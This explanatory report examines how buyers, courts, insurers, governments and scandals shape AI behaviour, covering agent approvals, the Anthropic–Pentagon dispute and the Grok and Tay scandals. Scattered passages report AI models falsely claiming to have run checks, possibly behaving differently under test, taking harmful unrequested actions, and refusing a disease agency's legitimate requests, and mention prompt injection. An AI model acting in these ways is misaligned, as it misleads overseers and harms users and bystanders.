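In October, an agentic conversation averaged 112 turns, with a typical gap of 8.5 seconds between requests. At that pace, 112 steps take about 16 minutes. If someone had to spend 20 seconds reading and approving each step, the same job would take 53 minutes. An agent that doesn't ask for approval also frees its user to do other work or run several agents at once.

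In return, the user gives up the chance to stop a harmful step before it happens, such as deleting the wrong files or sending private data to a stranger. They may also understand less of how the agent did the work, which makes mistakes harder to spot afterwards.

### How closely people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on its API. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. People who are uncomfortable with the agent may stop using it before they reach 750 sessions, which could explain some of the increase.

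The study also measured how long Claude worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest stretches grew steadily instead of jumping when new models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. They became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing rapidly.

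Experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Anthropic concludes that people stop approving every step and start watching for problems instead. Experienced users may also be giving the agent harder jobs, which need more correction.

The approvals that people gave up had often been close to automatic. In Anthropic's later data, users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, so they evidently paid more attention to plans. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

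To test whether these approvals catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session was. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and developers may be more careful when their own files are at risk.

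Whether approvals are worth a buyer's time depends heavily on how many dangerous actions the reviewer catches. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is dangerous and that each approval takes 20 seconds. If the reviewer catches every dangerous action, approvals save time overall when a dangerous action would lose the buyer more than about 56 hours of work. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of them, the threshold rises to about 410 hours. At that rate, a buyer can reasonably decide to skip approvals. But this calculation counts only the buyer's losses and leaves out harm to others, such as customers whose data the agent leaks.

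### OpenClaw's growth despite security warnings

OpenClaw is a free personal assistant that runs on people's own devices and connects to the messaging apps they already use. It can read and write files, manage a calendar, shop and send emails. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. Its makers called it "the AI that actually does things".

On January 29, 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks published a warning titled *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). By then, more than 85,000 people had starred OpenClaw on the code-sharing site GitHub in about a week, and developers had copied its code over 11,500 times. By August 26, it had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 copies, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

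OpenClaw kept growing after the warning, though the warning may have slowed it. The project gained an average of about 10,000 stars a week after January, far fewer than in its first burst of popularity, but viral projects usually slow down anyway. A star is also only a bookmark, and many people who starred the project may never have given the agent access to their email.

Palo Alto Networks attributed the early enthusiasm to OpenClaw's capabilities and its built-in autonomy. OpenClaw's popularity doesn't show which mattered more, or how much people simply liked getting a free assistant in their usual messaging apps. Its maintainers have since worked on security, so the version people installed in August was probably safer than the one that prompted the warning.

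### Where buyers still want control

Larger organizations have been slower to give up approvals. When Anthropic made automatic checking the default for individuals and small teams, it left the feature optional for enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review the change. Administrators can also turn the feature off for everyone in their organization. Contracts and liability give these buyers more reason to be cautious.

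Some companies let agents work alone but review the result. At Adobe, agents build and verify pricing pages, and engineers review the finished changes. The payroll company Gusto adopted automatic checking because constant permission requests were leading its engineers to bypass them entirely. A product that asks for permission too often can therefore get less oversight than one that asks only when something looks dangerous.

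Anthropic found some support for this in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checking. People weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and flagged sessions aren't typical, so differences between users or tasks may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

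Outside Claude Code, people seem to supervise complex work less than simple work. In Anthropic's study of its API, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, so most mistakes could be undone.

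Agents can also limit their own autonomy. Anthropic trains Claude Code to ask when a task is ambiguous. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Most of these stops are useful to the customer, since Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, and only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting.

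### Whether buyers choose autonomy for itself

Claude Code is better evidence than OpenClaw's popularity that users value autonomy apart from capability, because they can change how often the agent asks for approval without changing the model. Many choose to be asked less often, so autonomy attracts users even when it doesn't come with a better model.

Capability still determines how much autonomy people will accept, and buyers apparently want autonomy from agents they already consider competent. Agents began using more tokens than people on OpenRouter only in February 2026, once a few models could do long jobs well. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

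The effect of autonomy on whether customers stay is less clear. Business customers who adopted automatic checking completed about 25% more code changes than others, but they had chosen to adopt it and may have been more productive to begin with. A company could test the effect by randomly assigning new customers to agents that ask users for input often or rarely, keeping the model and price the same, and comparing how many customers renew.

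Users can want an agent that seldom asks for approval and still want to be able to stop it. The experienced users who turned on automatic approval also interrupted more, and an agent that ignored them would have been less useful. Where people watch the work, the market should therefore favor agents that ask rarely and respond promptly to correction. This pressure is weaker when nobody is watching. The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning, when reviewers can't tell whether an agent would have stopped if interrupted.

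## What businesses and governments demand from AI suppliers

Organizations have reasons to want honest and reliable AI that people chatting at home don't have. A bank can test a model for weeks before buying it. If the model then misinforms customers, the bank pays for the damage, may have to answer in court, and loses some of the public's trust. Business demand therefore favors, to some extent, models that get things right and admit what they don't know, even if individual users prefer to be flattered. This pressure applies mainly to mistakes that the buyer notices or has to pay for.

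### What buyers can learn from tests

Testing before purchase works well for common faults. If a model misreads one invoice in twenty, a trial on a few hundred invoices will reveal it. Rare faults are much harder to catch. When a fault occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that n test conversations will all be clean is:

(1 − p)^n

If a buyer tests an AI system in 300 conversations and finds no bad ones, it can be 95% confident only that the rate of bad conversations is below about 1%. A company with 100,000 conversations a month could still have up to about 1,000 bad ones. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the buyer would need about 30,000 test conversations with no bad ones.

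This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but a reward-seeking model might not. Honesty is harder to test than accuracy because the tester has to know what the model did as well as what it reported doing.

Before the US Department of Defense uses a new Claude model, the department and outside cloud providers test its security and compare its behavior with that of earlier models and people. Anthropic doesn't perform or supervise these evaluations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A senior official nevertheless called the model a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If tests can't rule out hidden traits in any supplier's model, even a very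 demanding buyer can't tell which supplier to choose to avoid them.

### Whether reliability or coding skill wins business customers

Businesses were spending $177 billion a year on AI by September 2026, up from $33 billion a year earlier, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). Menlo is a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic, and its figures show Anthropic doing well. Two other sources measure suppliers' success differently. The payments company Ramp counts the businesses that pay each supplier, and its economist reports the results in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of which platform companies mainly use to build and run agents.

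| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of business spending on APIs (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Share of Ramp's business customers paying the supplier, October 2026 (Kharazian) | 44.8% | 40.6% | Not given |
| Share of 162 companies naming it their main agent platform, August 2026 (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | 24% |

Anthropic is far ahead in customer spending on models but far behind as a platform for building agents. This is possible because a company can spend most of its money on one supplier's models while running its agents on another's platform. None of the three measures shows why buyers chose as they did.

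Menlo's explanation is that "money follows capability", and most of the evidence suggests that this capability is coding. Coding tools brought in $34 billion, the largest share of the market for AI applications. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 69.2% of the problems on a hard coding test, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to investment analysts at PitchBook (2026).

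There is less evidence that buyers chose Anthropic because they trusted it. An investor's page from inter.capital credits the company's legal structure and safety research with making it the default supplier in finance, law, healthcare and defense. But the page has no data to show whether buyers chose Anthropic for those reasons or for its models' coding skill, and the Department of Defense was trying to get rid of Anthropic's products for most of 2026. Menlo's 2024 survey is better evidence. Among companies that had switched models, security and safety was the most common reason (46%), followed by price (44%) and performance (42%). But "security and safety" includes keeping company data private, which has little to do with whether a model is honest.

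Skill and reliability also overlap, since code that runs correctly shows both. Menlo observes that spending concentrates on work where agents can act, learn the workflow and verify the results, so buyers are selecting for reliability where they can check it. Honesty about the work seems to matter less to them so far. Arena found that even leading models claimed to have run checks they hadn't, and these models still sell very well.

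A few heavy spenders also dominate business demand. Among companies that use Ramp, 1% account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of these are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. The median company in this top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month, while the median company overall spends $16.32. If a hospital and a software startup want different things from a model, suppliers will usually give more weight to what the startup wants.

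Customer service is a useful test because its users can't check answers the way programmers check code. Its share of classified spending on Ramp rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects customer service departments to choose cheaper and faster models over the most capable ones, which would mean companies use less capable AI to speak to the public.

Price has also affected competition between the leading suppliers. Anthropic strongly resisted giving discounts, which gave OpenAI a chance to win large customers, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*. *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic.

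### Who pays for a wrong answer

When an AI makes a mistake, the company using it bears the loss first. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all offered to defend business customers against copyright claims and cover the damages, but their standard terms haven't offered the same protection for false answers. Such terms generally disclaim responsibility for accuracy and cap what the supplier owes, often at about what the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, a company that pays $50,000 a year and loses $2 million to a model's mistakes would recover at most about $50,000.

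Large customers can negotiate better terms. Other customers have a strong reason to look for a reliable model, but the supplier suffers only if they notice the mistakes and leave.

An early case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), showed that a company can be held responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It replied that he could apply within 90 days of buying his ticket. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy didn't allow applications after travel, and argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told him. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to dispute because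 the chatbot was part of the airline's own website.

Air Canada's chatbot had made a mistake in the customer's favor. A chatbot that wrongly tells people they have no right to a refund is much less likely to end up before a tribunal, because most of them will believe it. This can distort what a buyer looks for. Suppose an airline is comparing two chatbots, and each mistake involves $600. The airline has to honor every mistake in a customer's favor, but only one in twenty customers wrongly denied a refund gets the money back.

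| Per 1,000 answers | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in customers' favor | 2 | 1 |
| Mistakes against customers | 2 | 5 |
| Cost to the airline | $1,260 | $750 |
| Loss to customers | $1,140 | $2,850 |

Chatbot B makes more mistakes but costs the airline less. The airline would prefer the more accurate chatbot only if more than a third of wronged customers recovered their money. These figures are invented and leave out customers who stop flying with the airline, but they show how a company can select for reliability that protects it at the public's expense. Concern for its brand makes the company less likely to do this only if customers find out that the chatbot was wrong.

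### What lawsuits and regulators have changed

People harmed by a chatbot can also sue its developer, whatever the developer's contracts with businesses say. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with her suit against Character.AI over her son's suicide, including claims that the app was a defective product. That August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI.

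Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. Florida had already sued in June, and OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. The company points to its protections for young users and says it wants to work with the states.

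The US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from engagement. A year later it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had asked for documents on safeguards and privacy. Axios reported that Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models.

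OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its characters that November. We can't credit the lawsuits alone for these changes, because both companies also faced bad publicity, regulators' questions and proposed laws. But the changes closely match the complaints, since they mostly protect children and people in crisis.

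Everyday flattery is much harder to sue over than a death, where the family can show a court the messages that came before it. Someone who quit a good job because an assistant praised their business plan would struggle to prove that the praise caused the loss. Liability should therefore make severe, visible harms rarer but leave much of the milder harm in place.

Lawsuits can also uncover information that never reaches the market. Georgetown Law's list of questions, written by former regulators, covers what companies knew about sycophancy before release, who approved the release, and whether staff performance measures took sycophancy into account. Courts can order companies to hand over records on these matters. A plaintiff's lawyer would look for evidence like the Slack discussion in which OpenAI's staff worried about HH. The risk of disclosure gives companies a reason to act on such warnings,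 but also a reason to avoid writing them down.

### Insurers and certificates

Insurers could encourage companies to choose careful AI by offering them lower premiums, but many are preparing not to cover AI at all. In January 2026, the insurance data company Verisk introduced three standard exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, and the other two each remove part of that cover. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

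Verisk's definition of generative AI includes any system trained on data that can create text, images, audio, video or code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The exclusion removes cover from a company with a carefully tested assistant as well as from one with a reckless assistant. Both therefore have a reason to use less AI, or to be more careful because they now bear the loss themselves, but neither gets a discount for choosing a better model.

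It is too early to tell how common the exclusions will become. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expects insurers to quickly add some version of them to most kinds of policy. She also thinks some insurers will hold back, because an exclusion makes a policy less attractive, and others will cover the risk for an extra premium. In September, most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). The law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks existing policies may cover some AI losses, such as those from a failed logistics system.

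The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) gives suppliers an incentive for good behavior by combining insurance for AI agents with a standard, AIUC-1, that suppliers must meet. Its cofounder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make companies take particular steps to get certified. Certified agents undergo adversarial testing every quarter, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The tests cover made-up answers and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the voice AI company ElevenLabs has said that certification allowed insurers to cover its agents' failures for the first time.

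AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. That creates a conflict of interest like the one before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the banks' products. But AIUC would share in the losses if certified agents failed, whereas the rating agencies bore little of the losses on the products they rated. How well this arrangement works will depend on how much of the risk AIUC keeps. There isn't yet enough public claims data to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

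Insurance may also not cover the largest risks. Anthropic warned in its stock market prospectus that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### Neutrality rules for federal purchases

Governments buy AI for some of the same reasons as businesses, but they can add political requirements. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. In December 2025,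 the White House budget office issued guidance on how agencies should write these principles into contracts.

Under the first principle, the government demands much the same thing as business buyers do in the optimistic argument, and it is a large enough customer to matter. A buyer can test compliance fairly well with questions that have known answers. The second principle is harder to apply, because people disagree about what a neutral answer is. An order that names only one side's dogmas also gives suppliers a reason to worry more about offending the administration than about bias in general. A supplier that wants the contract could end up flattering the buyer's politics, which would be sycophancy toward an institution.

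Suppliers can comply with the order partly by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results, and agencies can make exceptions for national security systems. Suppliers can also build a separate version for government, in which case the rules need not affect what everyone else gets. There is no good public evidence yet on whether the order has changed the models that ordinary people use.

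### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a government and its AI supplier clashed over a defense contract because the government wanted fewer restrictions than the supplier would accept. This paragraph and the next four are based mainly on the California district court's August ruling.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, later got a special version called Claude Gov. In July 2025, the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

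In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth required every AI contract the department signs to permit any lawful use.

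Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power". He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he would declare the company a supply chain risk or consider using emergency powers to force it to provide its services.

Anthropic refused. That Friday, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". After the formal designation, a senior defense official still emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

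The government argued that a private company shouldn't be able to limit lawful military operations. The day before the ban, Amodei had said publicly that Anthropic understood that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it had never objected to particular operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said in a March court declaration that the company's leadership had suggested the department would have to call in real time for an exception to its rules. The court found no evidence that Anthropic could switch off or alter a model once the department was running it. The restrictions existed only in the contract, so Anthropic couldn't have enforced them technically.

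Two courts have reached opposite results, under different laws:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures temporarily in March. On August 27, she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government.
- In Washington, an appeals court declined in April to suspend a parallel designation and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge wrote that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk.

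On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

Neither case can make the Pentagon keep a supplier it doesn't want. MeriTalk reported that the department had completed about two thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June, and Outlook Business reported in *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* that the Pentagon planned to finish by September 30. So whatever the courts finally decide, Anthropic lost this customer to a competitor because of its two conditions.

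Many consumers took Anthropic's side, at least for a while. On the weekend after the ban, Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted ChatGPT from their phones nearly four times as often that Saturday as the day before. Downloading an app takes little effort, though, and these figures don't measure how many people kept using Claude.

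Businesses don't seem to have deserted Anthropic either. In October it still had more paying customers on Ramp than OpenAI did, and its share of API spending in Menlo's figures rose by 15 percentage points over a year that included the ban. The ban may still have driven some customers away while Claude's coding skill attracted others. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections, according to Nolan's article in Fortune.

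### Whether military buyers select for obedience

On Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen worries most that armies will pay for extremely obedient AI. He suggests that a larger consumer market could counterbalance that demand.

The Pentagon's behavior partly supports this worry. It gave up a model it considered excellent because the supplier wouldn't accept every lawful order. But it demanded obedience from the company, not the model. The two disputed restrictions were contract terms, and removing them wouldn't have changed Claude's weights.

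Some evidence suggests that governments also get more compliant models. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can interrupt a conversation in real time. Claude Gov's only monitoring safeguard records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and the safeguard can't intervene. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version in 2025, Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A disease agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, so fewer refusals were probably an improvement, but the case still shows how a customer's complaint can make a model more compliant.

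Military spending alone is probably too small to reshape the whole market. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than a tenth of one percent of what Menlo estimates businesses spend on AI. The government's influence went further because it tried to use its power over other companies. If Hegseth's order to contractors had stood, a supplier that refused the military's terms could have lost customers who had nothing to do with defense. This kind of pressure is the most plausible way for a military preference to spread into models that everyone uses. The California court called it a secondary boycott and found it illegal.

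Complete obedience would also be a poor specification for a weapon. An agent that follows any instruction it reads will follow an enemy's instructions if the enemy can slip them into its data. Armies need a model that obeys only the people authorized to command it. They also train soldiers to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and a military that wanted the same from its AI would have to buy a model that can refuse.

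Cowen asks whether models for the financial sector will evolve more like consumer models or military ones. Banks want agents that follow instructions, but they also have some reason to pay for agents that refuse illegal ones, because regulators can punish a bank whose agent breaks the law on instruction. A military has less reason to pay for such agents if nobody outside it can see what its AI did, or if the people who could punish the military are the ones giving the orders.

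The two uses that Anthropic refused would have most affected Americans under surveillance and people targeted by autonomous weapons, none of whom had any say in the purchase. The law protects them to some degree, but Amodei argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. If he is right, a promise to use a model lawfully protects them less than it appears to.

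## What public scandals remove and what they leave

Customers can only punish AI faults they notice, and a public scandal makes many of them notice a fault at once. The company then usually withdraws or repairs the product, and some customers may leave. This negative selection makes the behavior rarer but doesn't determine what replaces it. For example, after a weekend of mockery, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

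How much a scandal changes depends on what the company altered, how quickly, and whether it lost users or contracts. It also depends on whether the company removed the trait or only hid it. If a model has learned to produce racist text, a filter can block that text before anyone reads it, but the model's weights still hold what it learned. Removing the trait generally means retraining or replacing the model.

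### Three early cases

| Case | What changed | How fast | Afterwards | Trait or display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay, 2016 | Microsoft took it offline | About 16 hours | No paying customers to lose | The whole product went |
| Bing's chatbot, 2023 | Microsoft capped conversations at five turns | A day after the most famous transcript | Bing passed 100 million daily users in March | Display |
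| Gemini's images, 2024 | Google stopped Gemini from drawing people, then gave it a new image model | Days for the pause, six months for the repair | Alphabet's shares fell about 4% in a day and recovered within weeks | Probably the trait |

In 2016, Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot that wrote like a teenager, on Twitter. Users found that it would repeat whatever they told it to, and it was soon posting racist and antisemitic messages. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it posted more than 96,000 times, about 100 times a minute, before Microsoft suspended the account. Microsoft had stress-tested Tay, but Engadget's *Microsoft shows what it learned from its Tay AI's racist tirade* (2016) reports that the company hadn't prepared for a group determined to exploit a weakness. Tay's successor, Zo, avoided politics and religion, which limits what a chatbot says but doesn't change what it has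 learned.

Microsoft had much more at stake with Bing's chatbot, which it was using to challenge Google in search. In February 2023, the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The strangest answers tended to come in long conversations, so Microsoft capped conversation length, then relaxed the limit in steps. The cap itself did not change the model. The scandal may even have attracted people who wanted to see the chatbot for themselves.

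Gemini drew German soldiers of the Nazi era as Black and Asian because Google had tuned it to show a range of people and hadn't allowed for requests where historical accuracy required otherwise. Google had apparently tuned it this way so that a request for a doctor wouldn't always produce a white man.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to people publicly on Musk's social network, X. Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI told Grok in its published instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). xAI updated Grok again late on July 7. The next day, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, sometimes without prompting.

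xAI paused Grok's replies that same evening. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the company then removed the code it blamed, rebuilt the surrounding system and published the new system prompt. By xAI's account, an outdated instruction had slipped in and led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, however extreme they were.

Deleting the instruction would have fixed the problem only if the instruction were its sole cause. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist quoted in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids" and thought a real fix would probably require retraining. Musk came close to agreeing on July 12, when he wrote in a post quoted by Maginative that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much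 garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He also complained that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a "woke" Grok and a Nazi one.

Both explanations could be true, because an instruction can bring out a trait the model learned in training. xAI could test this by giving the deleted instruction to a later version of Grok. If that version still praised Hitler, the repair would not have removed the trait. According to The Decoder, the replacement instructions told Grok to assume that the media and X are biased and to trust its own "knowledge and values", which is risky for a model that has absorbed a lot of garbage.

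The scandal had little visible effect on xAI's business with the US government. On July 14, six days after the posts, the Department of Defense announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Such awards take months to prepare, so xAI's mostly reflected decisions made before the posts, but the department could have postponed it and didn't. The department later banned one of the four suppliers, Anthropic, over two restrictions in a contract.

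It's harder to tell what ordinary users did. xAI planned to launch Grok 4 on July 9, the day after the posts, so any drop in use caused by the scandal would have coincided with a rise in interest in the new model.

### Grok's images of real people

Half a year later, Grok caused a scandal by making images that users requested. Around the end of December 2025, people on X began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress them, and Grok posted the results. The group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. According to a summary of Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of those images, 81% showed people presenting as women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The 2% figure is rough because Google's Gemini estimated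 the ages.

The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) cites reports that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in less than two weeks (more than 200,000 a day), including thousands that appeared to show minors. These figures show heavy demand for the feature that caused the outrage, but not how many users Grok gained or lost.

Market selection did little to stop these images because Grok's users wanted them, and the people pictured mostly had no part in the transaction. A woman who deletes her account in protest doesn't stop others from using her photograph. On January 9, X limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make such images but also made the ability a paid feature.

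Governments acted more forcefully than customers did. Reuters (2026) reported temporary bans on Grok in Indonesia, the Philippines and Malaysia. On January 12, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation that could lead to fines or restrictions on X, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026). Two days later, X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess and reduce the risks of its services, and Bellissens (2026) writes in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that these risks had already turned into significant harm.

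xAI paused Grok within a day in July, but X took about two weeks to block the images. The company had good reason to hurry in July, because Grok was offending people in its own words and in front of potential customers. In January, a block meant refusing something that many users wanted.

The block restricted Grok's output but left the underlying ability in place, since an image model that can draw a clothed person and a naked one can still combine the two. That matters less here than it did in July, because the images themselves cause the humiliation, and a filter that reliably stops them prevents nearly all of the harm. However, people may find wordings that get past the filter.

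### Anthropic's reputation and its share offering

Companies might still fear scandals if investors punished companies for them, and Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 offered a rare chance to see whether investors do. Anthropic has built its reputation on safety more than any of its main competitors have. On November 18, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", that it has weakened its safety pledges, and that it "is not a safe AI company".

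The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatures by the evening of the first trading day.

Investors bought anyway. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, and they closed at $97.17, up 17%, according to KSL's *Anthropic surges after biggest IPO on record*. The company was then worth $1.75 trillion. American stock indexes hit seven-month lows the same day, as Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

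This is good evidence that the statement didn't cause a sharp sell-off, but it can't show that safety is irrelevant to investors. A first-day gain of this size is ordinary for an American offering, because companies usually sell their shares for somewhat less than the market will pay. The price was also very unstable. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it jumping above $111 and then falling below $100 within minutes. Swings that large would hide an effect of a few percentage points. Fortune later reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week and were about 45% above it by December 4.

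Investors had also heard most of the accusations before. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned in September and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, notes that Anthropic's own filing included 93 pages of risk factors, among them "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If this had lowered what investors would pay, the offer price would already have reflected it.

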